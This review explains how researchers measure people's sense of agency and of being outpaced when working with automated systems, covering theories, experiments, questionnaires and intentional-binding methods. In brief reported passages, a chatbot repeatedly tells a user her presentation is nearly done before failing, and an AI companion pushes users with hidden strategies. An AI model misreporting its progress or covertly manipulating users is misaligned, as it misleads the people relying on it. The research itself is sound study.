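# Loss of Agency and Being Outpaced by Automated Systems: How It Is Measured

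## What it means to lose the sense of agency or be outpaced

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Most people have it all day without noticing. An automated system that works alongside a person in real time can weaken this sense. It can also outpace the person by acting, or requiring a response, sooner than the person can form, carry out or check an action. Both can happen even when the task is going well.

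In *Becoming a Rapid Shooter in a Game Using Embodied Electrical Muscle Stimulation*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) put electrodes on the forearms of 13 volunteers and asked them to click a mouse button as soon as a circle appeared on a screen. A pulse of current could contract the muscle and make the click for them. On some trials the pulse came only 50 milliseconds (ms) after the circle. If a volunteer needs 250 ms to react unaided, such a pulse makes the finger click long before the volunteer could have moved it. Volunteers then rated the click on a scale from 1, "I did not press the right button to click", to 7, "I pressed the right button to click". Pulses that come too early lower these ratings, so people may feel that they contributed little to their fastest clicks.

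This is a case of pre-emption, in which the machine performs an action before the person would have done it unaided. Pre-emption may not harm anyone, and someone who wanted to react faster might not mind it. If it does cause harm, the harm is experience-level, meaning that it lies in what using the system is like for the person and may not show up in task results.

### Feeling, judgement and actual control

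The sense of agency has two layers. The feeling of agency is the immediate, unreflective sense of acting. The judgement of agency is the considered answer to the question "did I cause that?" Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes the feeling as a background buzz and gives an example in which the feeling and the judgement differ. Someone acts alone in a room and something unexpected happens. It does not feel like their doing, but they conclude that they caused it because nobody else was there.

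*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a small ghost moved that way, winning or losing points. The experiment measured the feeling of agency through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. The 47 participants included in the analysis showed binding between their key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. When asked, participants who had chosen the direction mostly said that they had caused the movement. Those who had only pressed the space bar, leaving the direction to the computer, mostly said that they had not, even when the ghost won points. The lack of binding in the second interval is limited evidence that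 participants did not feel agency over the movement, because that interval began with the computer's voice and the test could have missed binding between the participant's own key press and the movement.

Neither layer is a reliable record of who did what. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes both from the facts of agency and describes false positives (people feel they did something they did not do) and false negatives (people do something but do not feel responsible for it). Moore gives several examples of false positives. Many pedestrian-crossing buttons in New York do nothing because a timer controls the lights, but people keep pressing the buttons. Taxi drivers in St. Louis who were playing craps threw the dice harder when they needed a high number.

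False negatives are just as easy to produce. *Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) describes an experiment in which students answered easy yes-or-no questions by pressing keys while a partner's fingers rested on theirs. The partner heard no questions, but the students believed they were reading the partner's muscle movements. They got 87% of the answers right and credited the partner with 37% of the influence.

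*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022), a review of research on how much control people feel they have over machines, shows that automation can produce both errors. The table compares felt control with actual control.

| | The person feels in control | The person does not feel in control |
|---|---|---|
| **The person has control** | Someone types a letter and sees it appear on the screen. | Control kept but not felt: students press the answer keys themselves and credit a partner (Wegner and Wheatley). |
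| **The person has lost control, or never had it** | Control lost but the loss not felt: a game program discards a player's wrong commands, and the player feels more in control than before (Pagliari and colleagues). | A participant watches a flight simulator resolve a conflict between aircraft by itself (Pagliari and colleagues). |

The two mismatched cells call for different evidence. A player whose wrong commands are dropped without notice won't report a loss of control in any rating, so detecting it requires a record of which commands the program executed. For the students with the answer keys, a log of key presses would show full control but not their reduced sense of agency. Pagliari and colleagues cite a closer parallel from work with machines, in which the mere presence of a robot lowered people's sense of agency over events they fully controlled.

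### Where the sense of agency comes from

The comparator account explains the sense of agency by how the brain controls movement. To press a key, the brain sends a motor command to the muscles and a copy of it to an internal model of the body, which predicts how the movement will look, feel and sound. When the real sensations arrive, the brain subtracts them from the prediction. The person experiences the movement and its effect as their own if nothing remains, but this experience weakens or disappears if the difference is sizeable. Moore explains that prediction also helps the brain control movement, because waiting for feedback before correcting a movement is slow. The comparator account explains why people cannot tickle themselves, since a touch that the brain has predicted feels weaker than one from outside.

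Haggard accepts that prediction matters but raises two difficulties with explaining the sense of agency by comparing predictions with sensations. First, when the two match perfectly, the difference is zero, and it is hard to see how the absence of a signal could produce the positive experience of having done something. Second, people also infer after the event that they must have done something, much as they infer other causes, and the comparison does not account for this. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (2025) drops prediction altogether and proposes that the brain only needs to compare what happened with what the person wanted to happen. The dispute matters for automation because a machine can easily violate a person's prediction while delivering exactly what the person wanted.

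In *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016) tested whether the sense of agency depends on the steps leading to an outcome. Volunteers learned that one key produced a high tone and another a low one. When they pressed a key, a robot hand in front of them moved either the same finger or the wrong one, and they estimated the delay between the press and the tone. When the robot moved the same finger, the 16 volunteers in the analysis judged the delay shorter after the expected tone (about 397 ms) than after the unexpected one (about 444 ms). Caspar and colleagues take this difference as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. When the robot moved the wrong finger, the difference disappeared. They conclude that people track each step as it happens, but the experiment doesn't fully support this. After the expected tone, estimates did not reliably differ between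 the two robot conditions, and the statistics favoured no effect.

Wegner's account leaves the motor system out. Wegner and Wheatley hold that people infer their own agency in the way they infer that one billiard ball moved another. Three conditions govern the inference:

- **Priority:** the thought of the action comes first, at a suitable interval.
- **Consistency:** the thought fits the action.
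- **Exclusivity:** the thought is the action's only apparent cause.

In one thought experiment, a person looks at a tree on a windless day, thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and then sees it move. Anyone would begin to feel responsible for the movement. The feeling would not arise if the branch had moved before the thought, or if a lumberjack were shaking it.

Wegner and Wheatley offer two guesses at the longest gap between thought and act that the priority condition allows: about three seconds, roughly how long the mind stays on one thing, and 30 seconds, roughly how long an unrehearsed item stays in short-term memory. In their experiment, a student and a confederate moved a cursor together over a picture of small objects. On some trials the confederate forced a stop on an object, such as a swan, and the student heard its name over headphones 30 seconds before the stop, five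 seconds before, one second before or one second after. Students rated the stop as more their own intention when they heard the word one or five seconds before it than at the other two times. The effect was modest (statistically significant at the usual 5% level), and many forced stops failed, so only eight of the 51 students had usable data at all four intervals.

The cue-integration account takes in both camps. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, propose that the brain gathers several kinds of evidence about who acted, some from the motor system and some from the surroundings, and gives each cue a weight in proportion to its reliability. They borrow the rule from research on perception, where people who judge an object's size by sight and touch rely more on touch once an experimenter blurs the view. If cue *i* gives the estimate Sᵢ with variance σᵢ², the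 combined estimate S and the weights wᵢ are

S = Σ wᵢSᵢ, where wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

As an example with invented numbers, let 1 stand for "I did it" and 0 for "I did not". The motor cue gives 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the situation (a machine is visibly helping) gives 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The reliabilities are 1/0.01 = 100 and 1/0.04 = 25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the machine then interferes with the movement, the motor cue might still give 0.9 but with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its reliability drops to 6.25, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined estimate falls to 0.42. The values from the two cues are unchanged, so the person has lost much of the sense of agency only because the motor cue has become noisier.

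Moore and Fletcher add prior expectations using Bayes' rule, and in this example a prior acts like one more cue. A user with long experience of a tool that reliably follows commands might expect 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2, which would raise the 0.42 back to about 0.63. On this view, two people can use the same system in the same way and experience it differently.

The evidence for the account is suggestive. In one experiment that Moore and Fletcher review, a key press that usually produced a tone showed binding even on trials without the tone, so prediction alone was enough to produce it. When the tone was less likely, binding appeared only if the tone came, so the outcome must have produced it retrospectively. In another, researchers stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. Stimulating one region made patients report movements they had not made, and stimulating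 a different region moved their bodies without their noticing. The patients could not see themselves, so they had little other information to weigh against the internal cue. Moore and Fletcher call the support indirect, because nobody had yet varied the reliability of two agency cues independently. The account also somewhat stretches the rule it borrows from perception. That rule applies to cues that measure the same quantity in the same units, and it is not obvious that a motor signal and the sight of a helpful robot do.

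Reviewers have mostly settled on a mixture of this kind. *The experience of agency* (2013) divides the cues into those available before the outcome and those that arrive after it. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026) treats the comparator and Wegner's account as complementary, with the comparator closer to immediate experience and Wegner's account closer to retrospective evaluation. This division matches the distinction between feeling and judgement fairly well.

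### When a machine helps, delays or acts first

Timing, predictability and alignment with the user's aims determine whether people feel in control of a machine that acts with them or on them, according to *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026). The accounts agree on this but disagree about particular cases.

When a program steadies a shaky cursor, a strict comparator account predicts a loss of agency, because the cursor no longer goes where the hand's command would have sent it. If only the goal counts, the help should strengthen the sense of agency, because the cursor reaches its target more often. Wegner's conditions give conflicting predictions: success fits the person's prior thought, which should strengthen the sense of agency, but a noticeable helper is a rival cause, which should weaken it. Cue integration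 can accommodate either result, so it is hard to refute unless someone measures the reliability of each cue in advance.

The evidence so far fits poorly with the strict comparator. In the game from the table, the player steered a dot that responded late. Pagliari and colleagues report that players felt more in control when the program ignored their wrong commands than when it executed everything. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015) states the same conclusion in its subtitle, that performance matters more than the link between action and feedback. In a similar experiment, felt control rose even among players who knew that the program was behind their improvement, which is also a problem for exclusivity. In the flight simulator, however, felt control fell as the level of automation rose, meaning that the machine did more of the deciding and acting. Pagliari and colleagues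 suggest that the sense of agency depends on how much control the person still has. This fits the simulator better than the game, where players had less control but felt more in control. Perhaps good results sustain the sense of agency only while the person still has something to do.

All three accounts predict that delay weakens the sense of agency. The comparator predicts when a sensation will arrive as well as what it will be, so a late effect is a mismatch. In Wegner's account, a late effect no longer seems to be caused by the thought. In cue integration, lateness is evidence against "I did it", though a constant lag that a user has learned to expect should reduce the sense of agency less than an erratic lag of the same average length. Many experiments have found that the sense of agency declines gradually as delay grows. Delay also makes people worse at the task, which may explain some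 of that decline.

If the pulse fires before the brain has issued a command, the comparator has no prediction to match, and the person should lose the sense of agency. If the command is already on its way, the movement only comes slightly early, and the sense of agency can survive. Kim and colleagues found that the pulse could move people about 47 ms sooner on average than they would react unaided while preserving a moderate sense of agency, which is consistent with this account. Wegner's account is more permissive, requiring only that the thought of clicking came before the click and that the person did not attribute the click to the current. A machine that waited for the intention and then triggered the movement before the muscles responded on their own should therefore leave the sense of agency largely intact. Cue integration predicts that early pulses make the motor cue useless, so people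 rely on cues from their surroundings. Someone who wanted to click and saw a click happen might then feel they had caused it, though probably not if they had just felt a jolt in the forearm.

### Time scales

Whether a machine outpaces someone depends on what that person needs the time for. In movement, the margin is tens of milliseconds (47 ms in the clicking task). In conversation, people usually start to reply within a few hundred milliseconds of the other person's last word, so a voice assistant that treats every half-second pause as the end of a turn will keep interrupting its user. A driver needs seconds to notice a hazard, decide and brake, and longer to take back the wheel after automated driving. Supervising software agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, takes minutes or more. An agent may change 40 files in the time its supervisor needs to read two, so the supervisor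 has no real chance to check its work, despite being able to stop it at any moment.

The accounts above were built on events that last less than a second, and some extend to longer delays better than others. When an agent delivers a report after 20 minutes, an efference copy has little to do with it, and even the generous 30-second version of the priority window has long passed. Little remains to produce a feeling of agency, so the person has to rely on judgement. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reports the more hopeful finding that when people controlled the goal of a task, their control over the detailed movements made no difference to their sense of agency. If this holds for longer tasks, a supervisor who sets the goal and can change it may feel in charge of work that goes by too fast to follow. Limerick, Coyle and Moore also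 caution that intentional binding, the usual indirect measure of agency, may not suit interactions on much longer time scales, so it is least certain where the person is furthest from the action.

### Three indicators, and why task scores can miss them

Three kinds of evidence can show that a system affects its users in these ways. The first is a weakened sense of agency, in feeling, judgement or both. The second is poor mutual timing, where the machine acts too early or too late for the person, or where one partner does all the adjusting. Two musicians playing together each correct part of their last timing error, whereas a machine with a fixed beat leaves all the correction to the person. The third is disengagement, where people withdraw attention, checking or initiative from a task they are still nominally doing. Researchers can look for this in behaviour and in usage records.

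A task score measures what the person and machine achieve together, so it can miss all three. In the clicking task, an earlier pulse produces a faster click, so the score keeps improving after the person stops feeling responsible for the click. The score also doesn't show poor timing when the person compensates by hurrying or by skipping a check that happened not to matter.

Disengagement is perhaps the easiest to overlook because it may barely change the results. Suppose a software agent makes 100 proposals, of which 98 are sound. A reviewer who reads every one and catches one of the two errors ends with 99 good results. A reviewer who approves everything unread ends with 98, despite no longer doing the job. The difference becomes visible when a person has to intervene. Pagliari and colleagues cite a study of emergency braking in which drivers using cruise control took significantly longer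 to brake than drivers who had been controlling their own speed. The car's speed before the emergency would not have distinguished the two groups.

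## Ratings and questionnaires

The simplest way to find out whether people feel in control is to ask them. Answering takes reflection, so a rating measures the judgement of agency, and the feeling of agency only indirectly. Questions range in scope from one key press to a session with a tool to a person's life in general. This matters because someone who feels in charge of their life may still feel helpless when using a particular machine.

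### Single questions

Experiments with short trials often end each trial with one question, as the clicking task does with its seven-point scale. *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) describes another seven-point scale, used by Ebert and Wegner, who asked people moving a joystick how much their movement seemed to cause an object on a screen to move. The labels were "not at all" at 1, "somewhat" at 4 and "very much" at 7. Other researchers ask how much control people felt, or how responsible they were. These wordings are not interchangeable, because someone who knocks over a glass causes it to fall but has no control over where it lands.

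A single question takes a few seconds and measures a passing state. It has no factor structure, and only repetition can make it precise. If one person's ratings of identical trials have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average of 36 ratings has a standard error of 1.2/√36 = 0.2 points. When people answer a question only once, at the end of a session, there is no averaging to reduce the error.

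*Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people and robots. Only three used ratings to measure the sense of agency, and two of those relied on a single question about control. Most of the other studies measured the related need for autonomy. Only two of the 22 studies used the same questionnaire, so there is little basis for comparing ratings across robots.

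### Lasting beliefs and passing states

The best-studied questionnaire is the Sense of Agency Scale, designed to measure people's general beliefs about their own agency. Tapal, Oren and colleagues describe how they developed it in *The Sense of Agency Scale* (2017). They wrote 36 statements, gave them to 236 students in Israel and kept 13. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. They had expected one group but settled on two. After dropping two statements that belonged partly to both, they tested the remaining 11 on 408 adults.

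Five of the 11 statements measure positive agency, such as being in full control of what one does or deciding whether and when to act. The other six measure negative agency, such as feeling like a remote-controlled robot or finding that one's actions happen without intention. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The two scores correlate at only about −0.4, so feeling helpless is partly separate from not feeling in control.

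*A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale* (Bart, Wenke and Rieger, 2023) tested a German version on 517 people and also reports figures for the Hebrew and French versions. Internal consistency (McDonald's omega) runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how well the statements in a group measure the same thing. The retest figures show how stable people's scores were over two months, though the Hebrew study calculated them differently.

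| Version | Consistency, positive | Consistency, negative | Retest, positive | Retest, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| French | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| German | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The French consistency figures are weak, especially for negative agency. Bart and colleagues also removed a statement about movements being automatic because it did not fit clearly into either group. One explanation they offer is that "automatic" suggests a lack of control, while "simply", later in the same sentence, suggests ease. A similar conflict could arise in any questionnaire about automation, since automation is often promoted as making things easier.

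Scores on the scale are stable over two months, which suits a measure of lasting belief but makes it a poor test of how a recent interaction with a machine affected someone. Negative agency scores also have little room to fall, since the German sample averaged only 1.95 out of 7. The scale is more useful for describing people before they use a system, because those with a weak general sense of agency might react differently to it.

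Some researchers have rewritten such statements to fit a particular machine. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, used six items inspired by the scale. Glawe and colleagues review a study of delivery robots that used several items on control, free will, responsibility, intention and planning. Scores rose when a display showed the robot's predicted path and fell when it showed the approaching person's. Rewritten items can evidently detect a temporary state, but the original scale's reliability figures do not apply to them, so their reliability has to be checked again. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) did this by reporting the consistency of its four items at each of five levels of robot autonomy. Cronbach's alpha, an index similar to omega, ranged from 0.77 to 0.95.

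The Sense of Agency Rating Scale has a confusingly similar name but was built for a temporary state, hypnosis. In *Developing the Sense of Agency Rating Scale (SOARS)*, Polito, Barnier and Woody gave a preliminary version to 370 people after hypnosis, found two factors and confirmed them in another 113 people. The factors are *involuntariness*, the impression that one's actions came from elsewhere, and *effortlessness*, how easily the actions happened. *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues*, a virtual reality experiment, used a general form of the scale with small changes to three of the ten items. Participants thought back to the task they had just done and rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as that they had chosen how to respond.

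This general form suits work with machines better than a scale of lasting beliefs does, if researchers score the two factors separately. A good power tool should raise effortlessness without raising involuntariness, while a machine that takes over may raise both. A single total score could not distinguish the two cases.

Di Plinio, Arnò and Ebisch (2024) offer a broader 25-item inventory that measures selfhood, including agency, as both a lasting trait and a temporary state. One version of the agency questionnaire is designed for operators of heavy machinery, and *Initial Validation of the Teleoperator-Avatar Robot Interaction Scale (TARX)* describes a scale for people who control robots remotely. Its validation with operators of a robotic arm supported four factors. One is a sense of control, and the other three concern how the operator relates to the robot, such as how close they feel to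 it.

### Hurry and fluency

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), one of two widely used questionnaires that deal with pace, measures workload with six questions, on mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. For temporal demand, respondents rate how hurried or rushed the pace of the task was, on a 21-step scale from low to high. The rating describes a temporary state, and its internal consistency can't be calculated because it comes from a single question.

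Researchers often average the six answers into one workload score, which can hide a change in temporal demand, the rating of how hurried people felt. If a faster machine raises that rating by 12 steps and changes nothing else, the unweighted average rises by only two. Even when reported separately, the rating doesn't identify the cause of the hurry, so a writer racing a self-imposed deadline and a reviewer who can't keep up with a software agent could give the same answer.

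Fluency is the well-timed meshing of two partners' actions. Hoffman devised timing metrics for fluency and wrote an eight-item questionnaire about it for work with robots. Its items include statements that the team worked fluently together, that the robot was uncooperative and that the human was the most important team member. The questionnaire measures a temporary state of the team rather than of the person. The HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* gives it six of 13 guideline points (46%). Hoffman reported reliability and a test of validity, but no factor analysis to show whether the eight items measure one thing or several.

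Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, tested whether the ratings respond to timing. Each experiment varied a different aspect of timing and showed about 50 online viewers three videos of a person and a robot sharing a workspace. Most ratings did not change. The clearest exception was that viewers found the team more fluent when both partners spent more time active together and less time idle together. The data were about 18 times as probable if the videos affected this rating as if they did not.

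There was also very weak evidence (a ratio of about 1.5) that viewers thought the robot contributed more to fluency when it started its step before the person had finished theirs. If so, the scale could miss harm, because a robot that outpaces its partner could score well. However, the viewers only watched, and the person at the workbench might have disagreed.

### Sense of agency and user experience

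If the sense of agency matters to users, it should affect how they describe a product. Bergström and colleagues tested this by comparing three ways of giving a computer the same command: pressing a button, tapping a touchpad and tapping one's own forearm, which carried a sensor. In their first experiment, 21 people gave usable time judgements. Intentional binding was stronger with the forearm (about 96 ms) than with the button (54 ms) or the touchpad (41 ms).

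In a second experiment, 42 people used each device for three minutes to shoot at flying saucers. They had one bullet per target and could see their hit rate. After each game they filled in a questionnaire with three items on agency: whether they felt in control of the movements, their degree of control, and how far their press or tap seemed to cause the shot. Other items covered workload, usability, appeal and whether the device felt like part of the body.

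Participants rated the forearm higher than the touchpad on all three agency items, by 0.43 to 0.75 standard deviations, which agreed with the time judgements. The two measures disagreed when the forearm was compared with the button. The button had produced weaker binding, but participants rated it 0.40 standard deviations higher on degree of control, and the other two items showed no reliable difference.

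The probable reason is that players hit more targets with the button, about 96% compared with 92% for the other devices. After controlling for reaction time, a higher hit rate went with a higher rating for degree of control (a correlation of 0.22), better workload scores and a stronger impression that the device was practical. Reaction time was unrelated to the ratings. Players could see their hit rate but not their reaction times, so Bergström and colleagues suggest that perceived success influenced the ratings. They conclude that neither time judgements nor ratings alone are enough to judge an interface.

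The evidence for a link between binding and felt control is modest. It rests mainly on one pair of devices, and the researchers had no binding scores for the people who played the game, so they could not test whether players with stronger binding also reported more control. Players also found the forearm far more captivating and stylish than the touchpad, which may have raised its agency ratings. The effect of success on felt control is easier to believe because it matches the earlier finding that players felt more in control when a program discarded their wrong commands.

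### Questionnaires for AI assistants

Researchers have been slow to validate questionnaires for AI assistants. The closest recent work is *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which introduces two scales and tests them in three studies with 409 people in total. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has one factor, and the Teaming Perception Scale has three: the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution.

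The validation checked internal consistency and factor structure, and compared the scores with related ratings such as the system's competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. It also included partners of known quality, and as predicted, people rated human partners highest, then an agent that followed fixed rules, then an agent trained by trial and error. This is good evidence that the scales can tell a cooperative partner from a poor one, but it doesn't show that they can detect a loss of agency, because a competent machine that leaves the person with nothing to do might still seem cooperative. The self-contribution items are the most promising for detecting this loss, but someone would have to test them while varying how much the person actually does.

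Other studies use the technical term "agency". The questionnaire in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of creative AI, includes statements that a given feature increased, preserved or reduced "my sense of agency". This wording is direct, but users may understand "agency" differently from psychologists.

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Many linked the chatbot to a greater ability to shape their lives, which the paper distinguishes from the feeling of controlling one's actions. One business owner had asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using chatbots because she felt they had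 taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. If a questionnaire asked whether AI had increased her agency, she might well agree, but her answer wouldn't show how little control she had that night.

### Why ratings shift, and how to steady them

People rarely have a fixed idea of what a 4 out of 7 means. They work it out partly from the other conditions in the study, so the same experience can get different ratings in different company. Suppose felt control runs from 0 to 100 and people stretch the scale to fit whatever they have met:

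rating = 1 + 6 × (felt control − lowest met) / (highest met − lowest met)

If people fully adjusted their ratings to the range of conditions they saw, an assistant that leaves felt control at 60 would get a 1 when the other conditions leave it at 80 and 100, and a 7 when they leave it at 20 and 40. Real people probably adjust only part of the way, but even then an average rating above the midpoint doesn't show that a system is harmless.

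Even if people use the scale consistently, a finding that their sense of agency was reduced means little unless the researcher states the comparison. Among the studies that Glawe and colleagues review, two found a weaker sense of agency when people worked with a robot than when they worked alone. Another found a stronger sense of agency with a human-like robot than with a plain motor. These studies used different robots and tasks, and not all of them used ratings, but one robot could easily produce both results.

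People use rating scales differently, so studies usually compare each person's ratings across conditions. If one person habitually answers a point higher than another, subtracting each person's rating for unaided work from their rating for assisted work removes that difference. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) had each participant answer emails without AI, with an AI they prompted and with an AI that asked them questions. Participants rated both their agency and their control lower with the question-asking AI than in the other two conditions. They ranked the conditions almost identically for agency (an agreement of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), though the reported statistics imply a sample of only 12.

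The drawback is that people who experience several conditions may contrast them. Researchers can check for this by separately analyzing ratings from each person's first condition. They can also include the same two reference conditions in every study, such as unaided work and full automation. Anchored items help too. The label "I did not press the button" describes an event, so its meaning should depend less on the rest of the study than that of "low control".

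To account for the effect of good outcomes, researchers can keep performance equal across conditions, or at least record it and adjust for it, as Bergström and colleagues did. They should also ask about control, success and satisfaction separately, because a combined score would hide cases where users are delighted with work they did not contribute to.

Retrospective ratings can obscure brief losses of control because one number has to cover many moments. In the shooting game, a player who lost control for five of about 80 shots had to rate all the shots together. Later information can also change the answer. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, interviewed 22 adults who had chatted with an AI companion for a month. The chatbot's persistence had made some feel "pushed". When the researchers revealed its hidden strategies, participants judged the same conversations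 differently, and some felt empowered while others felt disenchanted.

Asking people during use keeps their answers closer to the event. *Measuring general sense of agency*, which presents a Japanese version of the Sense of Agency Scale, contrasts such general scales with the question of how much control a person feels over an event "at this moment". A question like this could appear at intervals during ordinary work, but it would interrupt the work. A person struggling to keep up with a machine may also ignore it, so answers would be missing when they matter most. Pausing the machine during the question would help, though it would also give the person a rest from the machine's pace. Replaying or rereading selected moments afterwards is less disruptive. Yun and colleagues did this with chat reviews, which support memory but do not remove hindsight.

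### Asking about being outpaced

No validated scale described here contains a direct question about whether a machine acted, or required a response, before the person was ready, though several items come close.

| Item, in paraphrase | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of the task was hurried (NASA-TLX) | Time pressure during a task | Whether the machine caused it, and whether the person could still decide and check |
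| I decide whether and when to act (Sense of Agency Scale) | Control over timing | Any particular machine or session |
| My actions happen without my intention (Sense of Agency Scale) | Something like pre-emption | Any particular machine or session, and speed |
| I chose how to respond (Sense of Agency Rating Scale) | Choice during a recent experience | Whether there was enough time to choose |
| The team worked fluently together (Hoffman) | Timing between partners | Which partner had to adapt |

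The statement about deciding when to act is closest in content to being outpaced, but temporal demand is the more practical match because it refers to a specific task. Using both, with the statement reworded to refer to the session, would distinguish someone who is only busy from someone who is busy and no longer controls when to act. The reworded statement would need its own validation.

A scale for being outpaced would have to cover when the machine acts before the person has decided, when it acts before they can carry out their decision, and when it requires an answer before they can check. These experiences may not form a single factor, since a supervisor of software agents might have ample time to decide on a goal but none to check the results. To test the scale convincingly, researchers would need to speed up the machine while holding task results constant. Scores for being outpaced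 should then rise even if satisfaction stays the same.

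## Judgements of time and brain signals as indirect measures

Ratings shift with success, wording and the other conditions in a study, so researchers have also looked for indirect signs of agency. The most common is intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its effect. Participants judge only when two events happened or how far apart they were, without being asked about control. Several careful experiments cast doubt on many researchers' assumption that strong binding indicates a strong feeling of agency.

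### Two ways to measure binding

The Libet clock is a small clock face on a computer screen, with one hand that goes round every 2,560 ms. A participant watches it, presses a key whenever they like and hears a tone shortly afterwards, usually after 250 ms. They then report where the hand was pointing when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) introduced the method to research on computer interfaces. The method uses four sets of trials, typically with 40 trials in each. The errors in this example (reported time minus actual time) are invented.

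| What happens | What the participant reports | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Key press alone | Time of the press | −10 ms |
| Key press, then tone | Time of the press | +15 ms |
| Tone alone | Time of the tone | +20 ms |
| Key press, then tone | Time of the tone | −30 ms |

The press seemed 15 − (−10) = 25 ms later when a tone followed it, which is the action binding. The tone seemed 20 − (−30) = 50 ms earlier when a press came before it, which is the outcome binding. Total binding is 75 ms, so the true interval of 250 ms seemed about 175 ms long. The trials with a single event provide the baseline, since people misread a moving hand even when there is nothing to bind. (Coyle and colleagues print the error as actual minus reported time, but their formulas give positive binding only if the subtraction runs the other way.)

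Real effects are similar in size. In the paper's first experiment, 18 people showed 43 ms of total binding when they pressed a button and 109 ms when they tapped their own forearm. Bergström and colleagues later also found more binding for forearm taps than for button presses.

Interval estimation doesn't use the clock. The researcher varies the delay between action and effect, and the participant estimates it in milliseconds or reproduces it, for instance by holding down a key. Suppose a tone follows a key press by 400 ms and the participant says 350. The error is −50 ms, but this alone doesn't show binding, because the participant may underestimate every interval. They therefore also judge a baseline interval between two tones that the computer plays 400 ms apart. If they say 390, the baseline error is −10 ms and binding is −10 − (−50) = 40 ms.

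This method needs only one set of trials per condition and leaves people free to look at what they are doing, so it suits work with machines. It can't show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect shifted. Estimates also depend on the length of the interval, because they drift towards the middle of the range of intervals a person has experienced. Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, found that people compressed longer intervals more, with an average correlation of 0.60 between length and compression. They corrected for this by fitting a line to each person's errors and analysing the residuals, the part of each error that the line did not explain.

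### Machines that assist, decide or obey

Coyle and colleagues used interval estimation to test computer assistance. Participants moved a mouse cursor to one of two targets and clicked, and a beep followed after 150, 400 or 700 ms. An algorithm gave the targets "gravity", which pulled the cursor towards the nearest one. At the mild and medium settings it pulled only while the person was moving the mouse, but at the high setting it carried the cursor to the target even if the person stopped.

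Across the 24 people in the analysis, the average error was −17 ms without help, −16 ms with mild help, +10 ms with medium help and +5 ms with high help. The overall effect was borderline (p = 0.05). The only reliable difference between neighbouring levels was between mild and medium help, with an effect of about 0.63 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test. People noticed the mild help, but their time judgements did not change. Coyle and colleagues suggest that there may be a tipping point up to which a computer can help without weakening the sense of agency. One jump of 26 ms among 24 people is weak evidence for a threshold, especially as high help, in which the computer took over most, produced no larger shift than medium help. A strength of the design is that every condition ended in the same click and the same beep.

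Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, ran the flight-simulator experiment in which felt control fell as automation rose. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, had to change course when another aircraft appeared on their path. They worked at four levels of automation:

- The person chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
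- The computer chose the heading, and the person set and engaged it.
- The computer chose and set the heading, and the person only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything while the person watched.

A message 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms later reported whether the conflict was over. Participants estimated this delay on every trial. After each block of nine trials, they rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

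Each step up in automation lengthened the estimates and lowered the ratings. Both effects were very large, with a partial eta squared (the share of variance a factor explains once other factors are set aside) of 0.69 for the estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. At the shortest delay, however, automation had no reliable effect on the estimates.

Berberian and colleagues also correlated the two measures within each person. The average correlation was −0.84, which they take as support for binding as a measure of agency. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation rests on four points and any two measures that both move steadily with automation will correlate strongly. Even the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 10 correlate at 0.89.

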